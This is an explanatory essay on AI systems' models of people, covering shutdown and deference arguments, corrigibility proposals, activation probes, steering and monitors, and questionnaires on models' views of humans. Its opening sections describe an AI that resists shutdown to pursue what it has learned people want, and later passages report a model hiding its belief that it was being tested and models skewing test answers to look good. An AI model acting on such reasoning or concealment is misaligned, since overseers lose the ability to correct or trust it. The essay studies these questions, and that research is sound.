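The ten-order test can fail too. Suppose the system can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. While it obeys, its predictions of the person's orders look perfect. Once the test ends, it may perform the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore every later command to shut down.

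### When the system has learned enough

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that even a system that starts out uncertain about what people want has no further reason to defer to them once it has learned everything it can about this. If the system can foresee this, it may also resist being shut down before that point.

Suppose an AI considers three possible human goals equally likely, and scores outcomes from 0 to 100 by how well they meet the true goal. It expects a score of 40 if it acts now on a compromise between the three, and 50 if it shuts down and leaves people to pursue their own goal, so it prefers shutting down to acting now. But it expects 90 if it avoids being shut down, watches people until it knows their goal, and then pursues that goal better than they could.

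Designers might try to remove this option by making the AI believe it can't learn people's goal by watching them. Arbital replies that the AI has a reason to defer only if people's actions reflect the right goal. If they do, the AI can learn the goal from those actions.

One reply to the argument is that the AI may be right. If its beliefs are accurate, people would be better off with 90 than with 50, and shutting it down would be a mistake. The argument is worrying only if the AI can become confident in the wrong goal. Critics think this is likely, and the impossibility result on learning biases from behaviour supports them, because it shows that even unlimited observation doesn't distinguish people's goals from their mistakes.

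The dispute is mainly between two research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the critics' worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want the paperclips.

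Another answer is that an agent can know what people want without knowing everything they know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew a person's goals perfectly could still lack a fact that would show its plan to be disastrous. For example, the manager might have heard yesterday that a court wants the files. This gives the agent a lasting reason to listen, as long as it recognises that people may know things it doesn't.

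*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that a system with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people benefits from letting them correct it. But it conjectures that most systems will have settled goals. If so, the off-switch result describes an exception that designers would have to create and maintain.

### Noticing that the model doesn't fit

A system could protect itself against a wrong model of people by tracking how well the model explains what they do. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to a small drone flying near a walking person. The drone continually re-estimates β, the parameter in the noisy-rationality formula for how reliably people choose the better option. The paper treats β as a measure of how far the drone can trust its own model, rather than how rational the person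 is.

Suppose a robot expects someone to walk to a door and considers two values of β. If β is 3, the person should step towards the door 95% of the time. If it is 0, the model doesn't help predict their steps, and they step towards the door half the time. If the robot starts out undecided, one step away from the door makes it 91% confident that β is 0, and a second makes it 99% confident. It then predicts that the person could go almost anywhere, and keeps its distance. Older observations gradually count for less, so the robot can regain confidence in the model if the person starts behaving as expected.

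The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared a drone using their method with two drones with a fixed β, one at 0.05 (very little trust in the model) and one at 10 (a great deal of trust).

| Situation | Distance kept from the person | Time to reach the drone's goal |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks straight to a goal the drone knows | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
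| The person avoids a coffee spill the drone doesn't know about | Greater when the drone re-estimated β | Shorter when it re-estimated β |
| The person visits two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when it re-estimated β |

The method therefore helped when the model was wrong and did no harm when it was right, though the people were recorded and so couldn't react to the drone. Researchers are still working on faster versions, as in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

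How a system interprets a low β strongly affects how it responds to correction. When the agent in the off-switch game can't make sense of the manager's decisions, it may conclude that the manager is irrational, which gives it less reason to ask. It may instead conclude from the same evidence that its own model is missing something, which gives it more reason to be careful.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to people teaching a robot arm. The robot estimated β for different combinations of the features it knew about. If β was low for every combination, the person probably cared about something the robot had no feature for.

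Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they tried to avoid a laptop, which was on the list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, the robot had low confidence in every explanation. But when the person started from a different position, some movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion from one of them.

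For corrections during a task, the robot used a quicker estimate:

β = k / (2λ × (effort² used − least effort² needed))

where k and λ are constants, and the least effort is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table. If someone pushes the arm down by 1 unit of force and sideways by 0.1, the difference in squared effort is 0.01. If they push it down by 1 and sideways by 3, the difference is 9, and β is 900 times lower. The sideways push was probably meant to change something else.

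A standard robot would still learn from the second push that the person wants the cup lower. The new method makes the robot change its preferences less when β is low. In a study with 12 other people, the method brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the intended ones when the correction concerned a feature the robot didn't know about (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the robot knew the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but didn't feel that the robot understood them better or did the task better.

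That last result shows a limit of the method, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one. The robot yields to the push and may make the same mistake next time. A system that handled spoken orders this way might disregard exactly the ones it most needed to understand, unless it also stopped or asked for an explanation. Asking about neglected features, as Merker and colleagues had a robot do, wouldn't be enough, because their method assumes that the feature is already on the robot's list.

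Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave. A system that can represent very many preferences will nearly always find some that fit a single correction, so it needs many varied corrections before it can detect that none of those preferences fits them all. This makes the method harder to apply to language models, which can generate a reason for almost anything a person does.

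### Accepting correction whatever the system believes

Designers could make a system accept correction regardless of what it believes about people. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system must have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and should preferably have a small incentive to keep it.

The drawback is that the system will obey mistaken orders. If the agent is 60% confident about the files, deferring to a manager who answers at random loses only 1 unit compared with acting at once, while ignoring a perfect manager loses 4. At 95% confidence, deferring to the random manager loses 4.5 and ignoring the perfect one loses 0.5. A fixed rule of obedience therefore looks too cautious for a system that is rightly confident. But if the agent is 95% confident when it should be 60% confident, the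 actual losses are 1 and 4, and the agent can't tell this from its own beliefs. Milli and colleagues similarly conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

Recent formal work shows that such a rule is hard to build into a system's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves this for systems that maximise a single total reward in environments where they can be shut down or can tamper with their own reward. No single reward function meets all five of a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every such environment. The proof does not rule out designs that keep safety separate from the main goal.

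*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept changes to that goal. The system doesn't need to be right about people first. The method worked in one experiment where the researchers put it in a model's prompt, but they haven't tested it in training yet. They also warn that a system could do serious damage before anyone asks for a change, or accidentally prevent its own shutdown while doing something else.

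Other proposals change the reason for deferring. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask, so its tendency to ask depends on the rewards being right, not on built-in uncertainty about what people want. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for systems that have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Such a system could be completely certain of its goal and still have no reason to resist shutdown.

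This leaves open whose orders a system should accept. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want a system to respond differently to shutdown requests in different situations. Designers could use this definition to decide in advance who may stop a system and when, so that the system doesn't have to judge people's reliability. For example, they could give the toddler's parents the off switch in the self-driving car and make the car obey them even when it is sure they are wrong.

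## Can a system's beliefs about people be read and changed inside the network?

Ratings, questions and orders to stop are all ways to try to correct a system from outside. Researchers can also look for a language model's beliefs about people in its activations and try to change them there. If a chatbot gives someone simplified answers because it mistakes them for a child, a probe might detect the error before the person does, and steering might correct it.

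### How probes and steering work

At each stage of processing, or layer, a language model represents every word of a conversation as a long list of numbers. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older open chatbot model, the list has 5,120 numbers. No single number has to stand for the user's age, but some combination of them may be higher when the user is a child. Researchers find such a combination by training a probe in four steps:

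1. They collect conversations with users whose ages they know.
2. They run the model on each conversation and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last word.
3. They give each activation a weight, and adjust the weights until the weighted sum is high for children and low for everyone else.
4. They test the probe on conversations they left out of the training.

A standard formula turns the weighted sum into a probability:

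P(child) = 1 / (1 + exp(−weighted sum))

Suppose a model had only two activations, and the probe's weights were 3 and −1. If a conversation produces activations of 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2.5, and the probe gives a 92% chance that the user is a child.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

To make the model treat this user as an adult, researchers could subtract 1.5 from the first activation and add 0.5 to the second. The weighted sum then falls to −2.5 and the probe's estimate to 8%. That drop follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the model's view of the user has changed. A change in the model's answers would be better evidence, for instance if it stopped recommending children's books.

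### Information a network holds but doesn't use

In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist, distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses. A probe can detect only the first. Suppose a user who mentions being retired asks how to convert a recipe from ounces to grams. The model's activations may keep a trace of the word "retired" in case it matters later, and a probe can learn to read the user's age from that trace. But if the model would give a 20-year-old the same conversion, the user's age played no part in the answer.

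Steering can help show which directions a network uses. If pushing the activations towards "child" changes the model's book recommendations, its answers can depend on that direction. But they may not depend on it in ordinary conversations, because steering can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

### A dashboard that shows the user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find enough real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations while playing users with assigned attributes.

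They trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations there. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. On conversations not used in training, the reading probes were right 94–98% of the time and the control probes 91–96%.

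To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered the model towards two contrasting kinds of user and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the users. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93–100% of the questions when the researchers steered with the control probes and 80–93% with the reading probes, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so the best directions for reading an attribute were not the best for changing it.

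Some effects were hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

The dashboard displayed the probes' estimates beside the chat and let users "pin" an attribute, which steered the model and produced a new answer. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the estimates were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

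A reading can be wrong about the user but still show what the model assumes, which anyone who wants to correct the model needs to know. One man complained that the chatbot took him for a woman and was suggesting dresses. The dashboard had his gender wrong, but it apparently matched the model's assumption.

Participants liked being able to correct the chatbot without typing a long description of themselves. They also wanted to see the user model, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average, though five of them found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot inferred about them. They tried other settings and found biases that the researchers hadn't expected. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his Maldives trip from ten days to eight.

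One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male on the dashboard. Correcting the model's belief about her gender would not have helped, because its answers were worse when it correctly believed she was a woman. The fault was in how it treated women in general, which the dashboard didn't let her change.

### Do the probes only pick up the user's wording?

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reanalysed the conversations that Chen and colleagues used. He trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the text, without access to a language model's activations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original probes.

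| Attribute | Wording of the whole conversation | Wording of the user's messages | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

Wording alone predicted the attributes about as well as the activations did. All four reading probes scored within the margin of error of the classifier that used the whole conversation, and all four control probes scored slightly below it. The classifier also learned patterns specific to the models that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three attributes he could test.

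Garg proposes judging every probe against a *floor*, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and a *ceiling*, which is the best score the full input allows:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with the ceiling set at 100%, the share is (94 − 92) / (100 − 92), or 25%. But the floor's margin of error is 89% to 94%, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 45%. The probes' high accuracies therefore can't establish that the model has formed a belief about its user.

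Chen and colleagues' conversations were written to make the user's attributes apparent. If a user mentions a pension and grandchildren, a word-counting classifier and a model with a firm belief about the user's age will both get the age right, so comparing their scores can't show whether the model has that belief.

A better test would use clues that require outside knowledge. For example, Japanese users could mention Mount Fuji in the training conversations and Shibuya Crossing in the test conversations. A classifier that had never seen the word "Shibuya" couldn't connect it with Japan, but a language model could. If a nationality probe still identified the Japanese users, it would be using something the model had inferred.

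Probes for other subjects have passed a similar test. Garg cites other researchers who trained probes to detect whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a classifier that used only the wording was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Garg's method doesn't test what a network uses, so the steering results are still evidence that these directions affect the model's answers. But a direction learned from role-played conversations may also capture the topics and style that went with each kind of user. Steering along it could make the answers more stereotypically feminine even if the model has no separate belief that the user is a woman.

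Any attributes that tend to occur together can mislead a probe in this way. If the wealthy users in a dataset also write longer sentences, a probe for wealth may measure sentence length. Chrupała (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, proposes the reverse, using features such as vocabulary and syntax to predict the activations, so that researchers can compare how much each feature contributes. The method could help show whether a user's age explains anything in the activations that their wording doesn't.

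### Training on the model's own answers

Belief Self-Distillation, the method Holmov and colleagues used to edit a model's view of its users, takes its labels from the model itself. Labels that record who the user really is may not show what the model believes. The researchers showed each of three small open models about 58,000 texts, a mix of real conversations and prompts designed to get harmful answers. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of each user, such as income, education and trust in AI, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

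The method uses two copies of the model, neither of which changes during training. The *teacher* reads the conversation, and a grid of numbers, A, compresses its 4,096 activations at one layer into a *user vector* of 128 numbers. The *student* receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A second grid, B, expands the user vector and adds it to the student's activations:

user vector = A × teacher's activations

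student's new activations = student's activations + B × user vector

Training adjusts only A and B to minimise the *loss*, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded answers and the student's answers. Suppose the model originally gave a user a 70% chance of a low income, 20% of a middle income and 10% of a high one. If the student gives each a one-in-three chance, the divergence is 0.30. If it gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence falls to 0.03. Anything the student learns about this user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

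Probes could read the model's answers from the user vector nearly as well as from the full activations. To steer the model, the researchers averaged the vectors separately for two groups, such as users the model took for men and users it took for women, and added the difference between the averages through B. The table shows how often this changed the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with steering the activations directly or in a random direction.

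| Model | Random direction | Full activations | User vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 21% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 38% | 51% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 15% | 21% | 44% |

The comparison favours the user vector, because the researchers measured success with the same kind of multiple-choice questions they had used to train A and B, whereas steering the full activations had no such training. Holmov and colleagues also give examples in which steering changed the main character of a story or the choice of a film. These show that the effect can extend to ordinary answers, but not how often it does.

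Steering also had side effects. When the researchers targeted one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time on average. At that rate, a user who corrected the model's belief about their gender would also change about four other beliefs. Some such changes are reasonable, since a model that learns someone went to university might also raise its estimate of their income, but others would replace correct beliefs with wrong ones.

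Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, explain why steering is likely to have side effects. It works best if each concept has its own direction in the activations, but networks may store more concepts than they have activations, in which case the directions overlap. Several corrections made at once could therefore strengthen or cancel one another. Changing what a system believes about a user can also weaken its safety behaviour, because those beliefs partly determine whether it refuses a request.

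Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on messages in which users state an attribute outright, for example by writing "I don't have much money" before an unrelated request. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.34, these probes scored 0.99 on similar statements from Llama but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements.

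Part of that drop may be due to a change in what counted as correct. For the explicit statements, the correct answer was what the user had said, while for natural conversations it was the model's own multiple-choice answer, which was also the kind of answer used to train the natural-conversation probes. Still, a score of 0.43 is a reason not to rely on probes trained on users who state who they are.

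The model's answers are not a perfect guide to its beliefs either. When Holmov and colleagues reworded each question and changed the order of the options, the model gave its most common answer only 72–78% of the time. Unlike Garg, they also did not compare their probes with a classifier that saw only the text, so some of the information in the user vector may also reflect wording.

### Translating activations into text

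A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tuned a second language model, the decoder, on a model's activations paired with questions and answers about them. Researchers can then ask the decoder new questions in ordinary language, such as what instructions the first model is following.

The research lab Transluce applied this method to models' beliefs about users in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025). The researchers first inferred what a model assumes about a user, which they call a *revealed belief*, from the model's answers to follow-up questions. For example, a model that names an office in Tokyo when asked where to renew a driving licence evidently assumes that the user lives in Japan. They then trained decoders for two Llama models on up to 109,000 examples covering 74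 attributes, and kept six other attributes, including gender and age group, for testing.

On real conversations, the decoder for the smaller model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when researchers asked the model directly. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. We would expect this higher agreement if the decoder were reading the model's assumptions, including the mistaken ones.

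The decoder is itself a language model, so it might infer a user's gender from traces of their words even if the first model had not. Choi and colleagues therefore changed the first model's activations and checked whether its answers changed as the decoder predicted. Decoders that read a single middle layer were often good enough for reading beliefs, but steering worked reliably only with decoders that read every layer. The researchers also made more targeted edits by tracing how the first model produced an answer. The decoder predicted the effects of these edits, although it had never been trained on such edits.

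In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, without questions or labels. The first copy describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations.

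In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative over the course of training, and could mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. In a check before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could contain a false statement and still help the second copy reconstruct the activations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

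These tools are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Such monitors could be especially useful for detecting beliefs about users, because the latest GPT and Claude models rarely mention in their reasoning who they are talking to.

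Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the mistake it detects is rare. Suppose a chatbot takes an adult for a child in 1% of conversations, and a monitor correctly classifies 95% of the conversations with this mistake and 95% of those without it. In 10,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 mistakes but also flag 495 conversations with no mistake. About five in six of its alarms would be false. Its alarms would be reliable enough to prompt the chatbot to ask the user's age, but not to trigger automatic steering.

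### Finding beliefs about people in general

All of these methods read a model's beliefs about the person it is talking to. When a user pins an attribute on the dashboard, the change applies only to that user's conversation. With the next user, the model still starts from its default assumptions, including those about how people think and behave.

Holmov and colleagues come closest to examining such defaults. In all three models, the user vectors were very similar across conversations, and the researchers treat their average as the model's default user. The probes classified this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, but only the last with high confidence.

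But the default seems to depend on how researchers look for it. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, though Holmov and colleagues' probes had found a male default in a model from the same family. Even a reliable default would only show who the model expects to be typing, not how rational or honest it expects people to be.

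Those expectations are harder to find with a probe, because a probe learns from differences. Users' ages vary from one conversation to another, so researchers can compare the activations. If a model always expects people to maximise expected value, there is nothing to compare. Researchers would have to make the expectation vary, for instance by asking the model about different groups. Earlier tests suggest this is possible, since GPT-4o predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people.

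A test for expectations about rationality could have four steps:

1. Ask the model how members of many different groups would choose between gambles, and score how rational it expects each group to be.
2. Train a probe to read these scores from the activations for some groups, and test it on groups described in different words. Compare it with a classifier that sees only the descriptions.
3. Ask the model what "a person" would choose, without further description, and steer it towards expecting less rational behaviour.
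4. Compare the new predictions with people's recorded choices, using gambles that played no part in the earlier steps.

The fourth step matters because people can depart from rationality in different ways. Suppose the model predicts that 95% of people will take the coin toss over the certain $45, when only 30% do. If the researchers steer with a direction that represents careless choice, the prediction will move towards 50%, the rate for people who choose at random. To bring it down to 30%, they would need a direction that represents avoiding risk.

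Better predictions alone wouldn't show that the researchers had corrected the model's view of people. Steering might have just made the model worse at calculating expected values, so they should check that it can still do the arithmetic. They should also test inverse inference. If the model now expects people to avoid risk, it should be less inclined to conclude that a customer who takes the $45 disapproves of gambling. Since changing one belief can change others, they should also check that the model hasn't started treating its own user as less competent.

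Beliefs about people's honesty would need a separate test. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe how researchers find directions for concepts such as honesty by comparing a network's activations on contrasting inputs. A direction found from honest and dishonest statements might show whether the model classifies a particular statement as honest, but not its estimate of how often strangers lie. To find that estimate, researchers could ask the model to predict how many people in different places would return a lost wallet, and check whether steering brings its answers closer to the results of real experiments.

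Even a direction that passed all these tests would have to be applied every time the model ran, because steering does not change the network's weights.

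## Can training or instruction give a system a more accurate view of people?

A correction made through training changes a network's weights, so it should carry over to every conversation. An instruction works only while it is in the prompt, but anyone can write one and check its effect immediately. Ni and colleagues measured how language models view human nature, then compared a learning procedure with prompts as ways of improving that view.

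One study adapted a questionnaire by the psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman that asks people how much they agree with statements about other people. The original has 14 statements on each of six dimensions.

| Dimension | Someone with a high score thinks that people |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | are honest and reliable |
| Altruism | care about others |
| Independence | keep to their convictions under pressure |
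| Strength of will and rationality | understand themselves and control their own lives |
| Complexity | are hard to understand |
| Variability | differ from one another |

Human respondents who rate others as trustworthy also tend to rate them as somewhat more altruistic, independent and strong-willed. Ratings of complexity and variability are separate from these ratings, since someone can find people very complicated without thinking well or badly of them.

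Ni and colleagues found that models generally lacked trust in people, and that more intelligent models trusted people less. To change this, they developed *mental loop learning*, in which a model keeps revising its values as it works through invented moral scenarios. This method raised the models' trust significantly more than prompting them with a persona or an instruction.

### More trust or more accuracy?

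Training a model to give higher estimates of people's honesty doesn't necessarily make those estimates more accurate. Suppose 60% of people would return a lost wallet, and a model estimates 40%. If training raises the estimate to 80%, it has doubled but is still off by 20 percentage points.

Training should not raise all six scores. In the tests described earlier, models expected people to be more rational than they are and predicted answers that were more alike than people's real ones. If the questionnaire captured those expectations, an accurate model would need a lower score for rationality and a higher one for variability.

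Checking whether a model trusts people the right amount requires data on how much people repay trust. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, used the trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and a second player decides how much to return. They asked 20 models what share of the tripled money the second player would return. In earlier games between people, second players returned an average of 37.2%.

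To find each model's default expectation, the researchers showed it the results of five games and asked it to predict the next. They then generated five new games from its prediction, showed it those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Suppose a model expects people to return 37% and gives that expectation the same weight as the five examples combined. If the first examples show people returning 90%, its first four predictions will be about 64%, 50%, 44% and 40%, and later ones will settle near 37%, as they would from any other starting examples.

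GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to people's real behaviour, while GPT-5.2's and Grok 4.1 Fast's predictions of how much people would return were too low. Making GPT-5.2 more trusting would therefore improve its accuracy, up to a point, but the same change would probably make GPT-4.1 less accurate. Models that scored higher on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, did not make significantly more accurate predictions.

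GPT-4.1's expectations were also somewhat related to how it played. When it played second, a formula that used its measured expectation predicted how much it would return, with a typical error of 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same formula with no particular expectation had a typical error of 0.161.

### Where the distrust may come from

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored below a sample of 5,171 adults on all four scales. The safety scale is the most relevant here because it covers whether the world is cooperative or cut-throat.

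They also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The version trained only to predict text scored within the human range for good, safe and alive. The version Meta trained further to be a helpful and harmless assistant scored significantly lower on all three. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in many requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. However, comparing one pair of models can't show which part of the training was responsible.

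If they are right, developers could search their training data for the cause of the distrust instead of adding a separate treatment afterwards. They could give the questionnaire to a model after each stage of training and see when its answers change.

GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, had the lowest scores for "good" and "safe", while the far more capable Claude Opus 5 was close to the human average. This differs from the pattern Ni and colleagues found, in which more capable models were more distrustful. But their questionnaire is about people, while this one is mostly about the world.

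On a second questionnaire, which did ask about human nature, all eight models described people as both rational and irrational, and as products of both biology and environment, which is not a bleak view.

A model that moves towards the average of the adults in the comparison becomes more like them, but it may not become more accurate. The average reflects their attitudes, and people can be wrong about how dangerous the world is. These adults were also volunteers, mostly from the United States.

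### What does a questionnaire measure in a language model?

Psychologists use several statements for each trait because people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. Someone who says they like parties will probably also say they make friends easily. This pattern suggests that the answers have a common cause, such as extraversion.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) looked for such patterns in the answers of 365 British people and in about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. On a general personality questionnaire, people's answers mostly grouped into the standard six traits as expected, but the researchers couldn't get a usable fit for the models' answers. On a questionnaire about traits such as cruelty and entitlement, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no common pattern. GPT-4 Turbo's answers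 to some statements never varied, so the researchers couldn't analyse them.

Averaging the answers would still have given each model a score for cruelty. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that such questionnaires don't measure the same traits in models as in people, and that the traits may not exist in models.

The analysis treats each model as a population, which the paper acknowledges is an assumption. If a model is more like one individual, the missing pattern is less surprising, because one person who answered the same questionnaire 400 times might not produce it either. The study is therefore better evidence that a model's score shouldn't be compared with human averages than that the model has no attitudes.

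Researchers disagree about how stable the answers are. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' scores changed more than people's when they retook a questionnaire, and that rewording the statements also changed the scores. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found little variation when they repeated their questionnaires under the same conditions, but a model's scores rose on all four scales after two copies of it exchanged 60 messages. So an attitude that looks stable in a test may still change during a long conversation.

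Models may also give answers that make them look good. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* describes a study in which models could recognise a personality test from a few questions and shifted their answers towards socially desirable ones. The researchers compared the shift to an average person moving into the top 10% for extraversion. This bias can't easily explain the low trust that Ni and colleagues found, because expressing distrust doesn't make a model look good. It could explain part of an increase in trust after training, if the training taught the model which answers sound virtuous.

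A leading question can instead draw out a less accurate view of people. NDTV's *'They Don't Have Principles'* reports that the firm ModelCompare asked 14 recent models for their "most controversial take about humans" and told them not to hedge. Most gave cynical answers about group loyalty or self-deception, though Claude Opus 5.5 said that people are more decent than they believe. Asking for a controversial take encourages cynical answers, so these are weak evidence of what the models expect from people.

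Training can also teach a model to avoid taking a position. *RLHF shapes how LLMs see themselves* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 gave the neutral answer to all 40 statements in a questionnaire. Its average score would look like a balanced view, even though the model had expressed none.

A model's statements about itself are a poor guide to its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was about the same (0.28) when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. A model's statement that it trusts people is therefore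 little evidence that it would recommend lending them money.

Models can contain a good deal of information about human attitudes that their own answers don't show. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, researchers gave models the personality scores of 816 people and asked them to answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The relationships between questionnaires in the models' answers closely matched those in the people's real answers, with an R² above 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. Asking a model to predict people's answers is therefore a better test of what it has learned about them than asking for its opinion of them.

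### Training on what people did

Developers can train a model directly on records of human behaviour. Centaur is a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The training data described each experiment in words, and the model learned to predict what the participant chose. In its developers' tests, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment.

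Centaur's developers called it a model of human cognition. Critics dispute this because a system can predict people's choices without making them the way people do. For example, people quickly forget a long list of digits, while a language model can copy one from its prompt. A model could learn how many digits people usually remember without having a memory that fails like theirs. This difference matters to psychologists who want to use Centaur to explain the mind. But accurate predictions may be enough to correct a system's expectations of people, as long as the predictions stay accurate in situations unlike the experiments.

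Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned their Socrates models on social science surveys instead. In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues tested Centaur and four versions of Socrates alongside general-purpose models. Two of the Socrates versions learned by copying people's recorded answers, and the other two by comparing better and worse answers.

The table shows how well the models predicted people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of statements in a personality questionnaire. The last column gives the distance between the predicted and real spread of ratings when the models had only demographic details. The lowest distance that could be expected was 0.26.

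| Model | Economics contest | Ratings predicted from demographics | Ratings predicted from the person's other answers | Distance from the real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 32.4% | 48.0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.8% | 28.4% | 43.9% | 1.02 |
| Centaur 70B | 37.7% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.43 |
| Socrates Llama 8B, copying | 0.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.55 |
| Socrates Llama 8B, comparing | 39.7% | 24.7% | 28.4% | 0.93 |
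| Socrates Qwen 14B, copying | 0.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 0.69 |
| Socrates Qwen 14B, comparing | 70.3% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 1.01 |

Centaur and the copying versions of Socrates came closest to the real spread of ratings, but they were worse than the general-purpose models at predicting individuals. The smaller copying version did no better with a person's other answers than with only their demographic details, so it apparently did not use the extra information.

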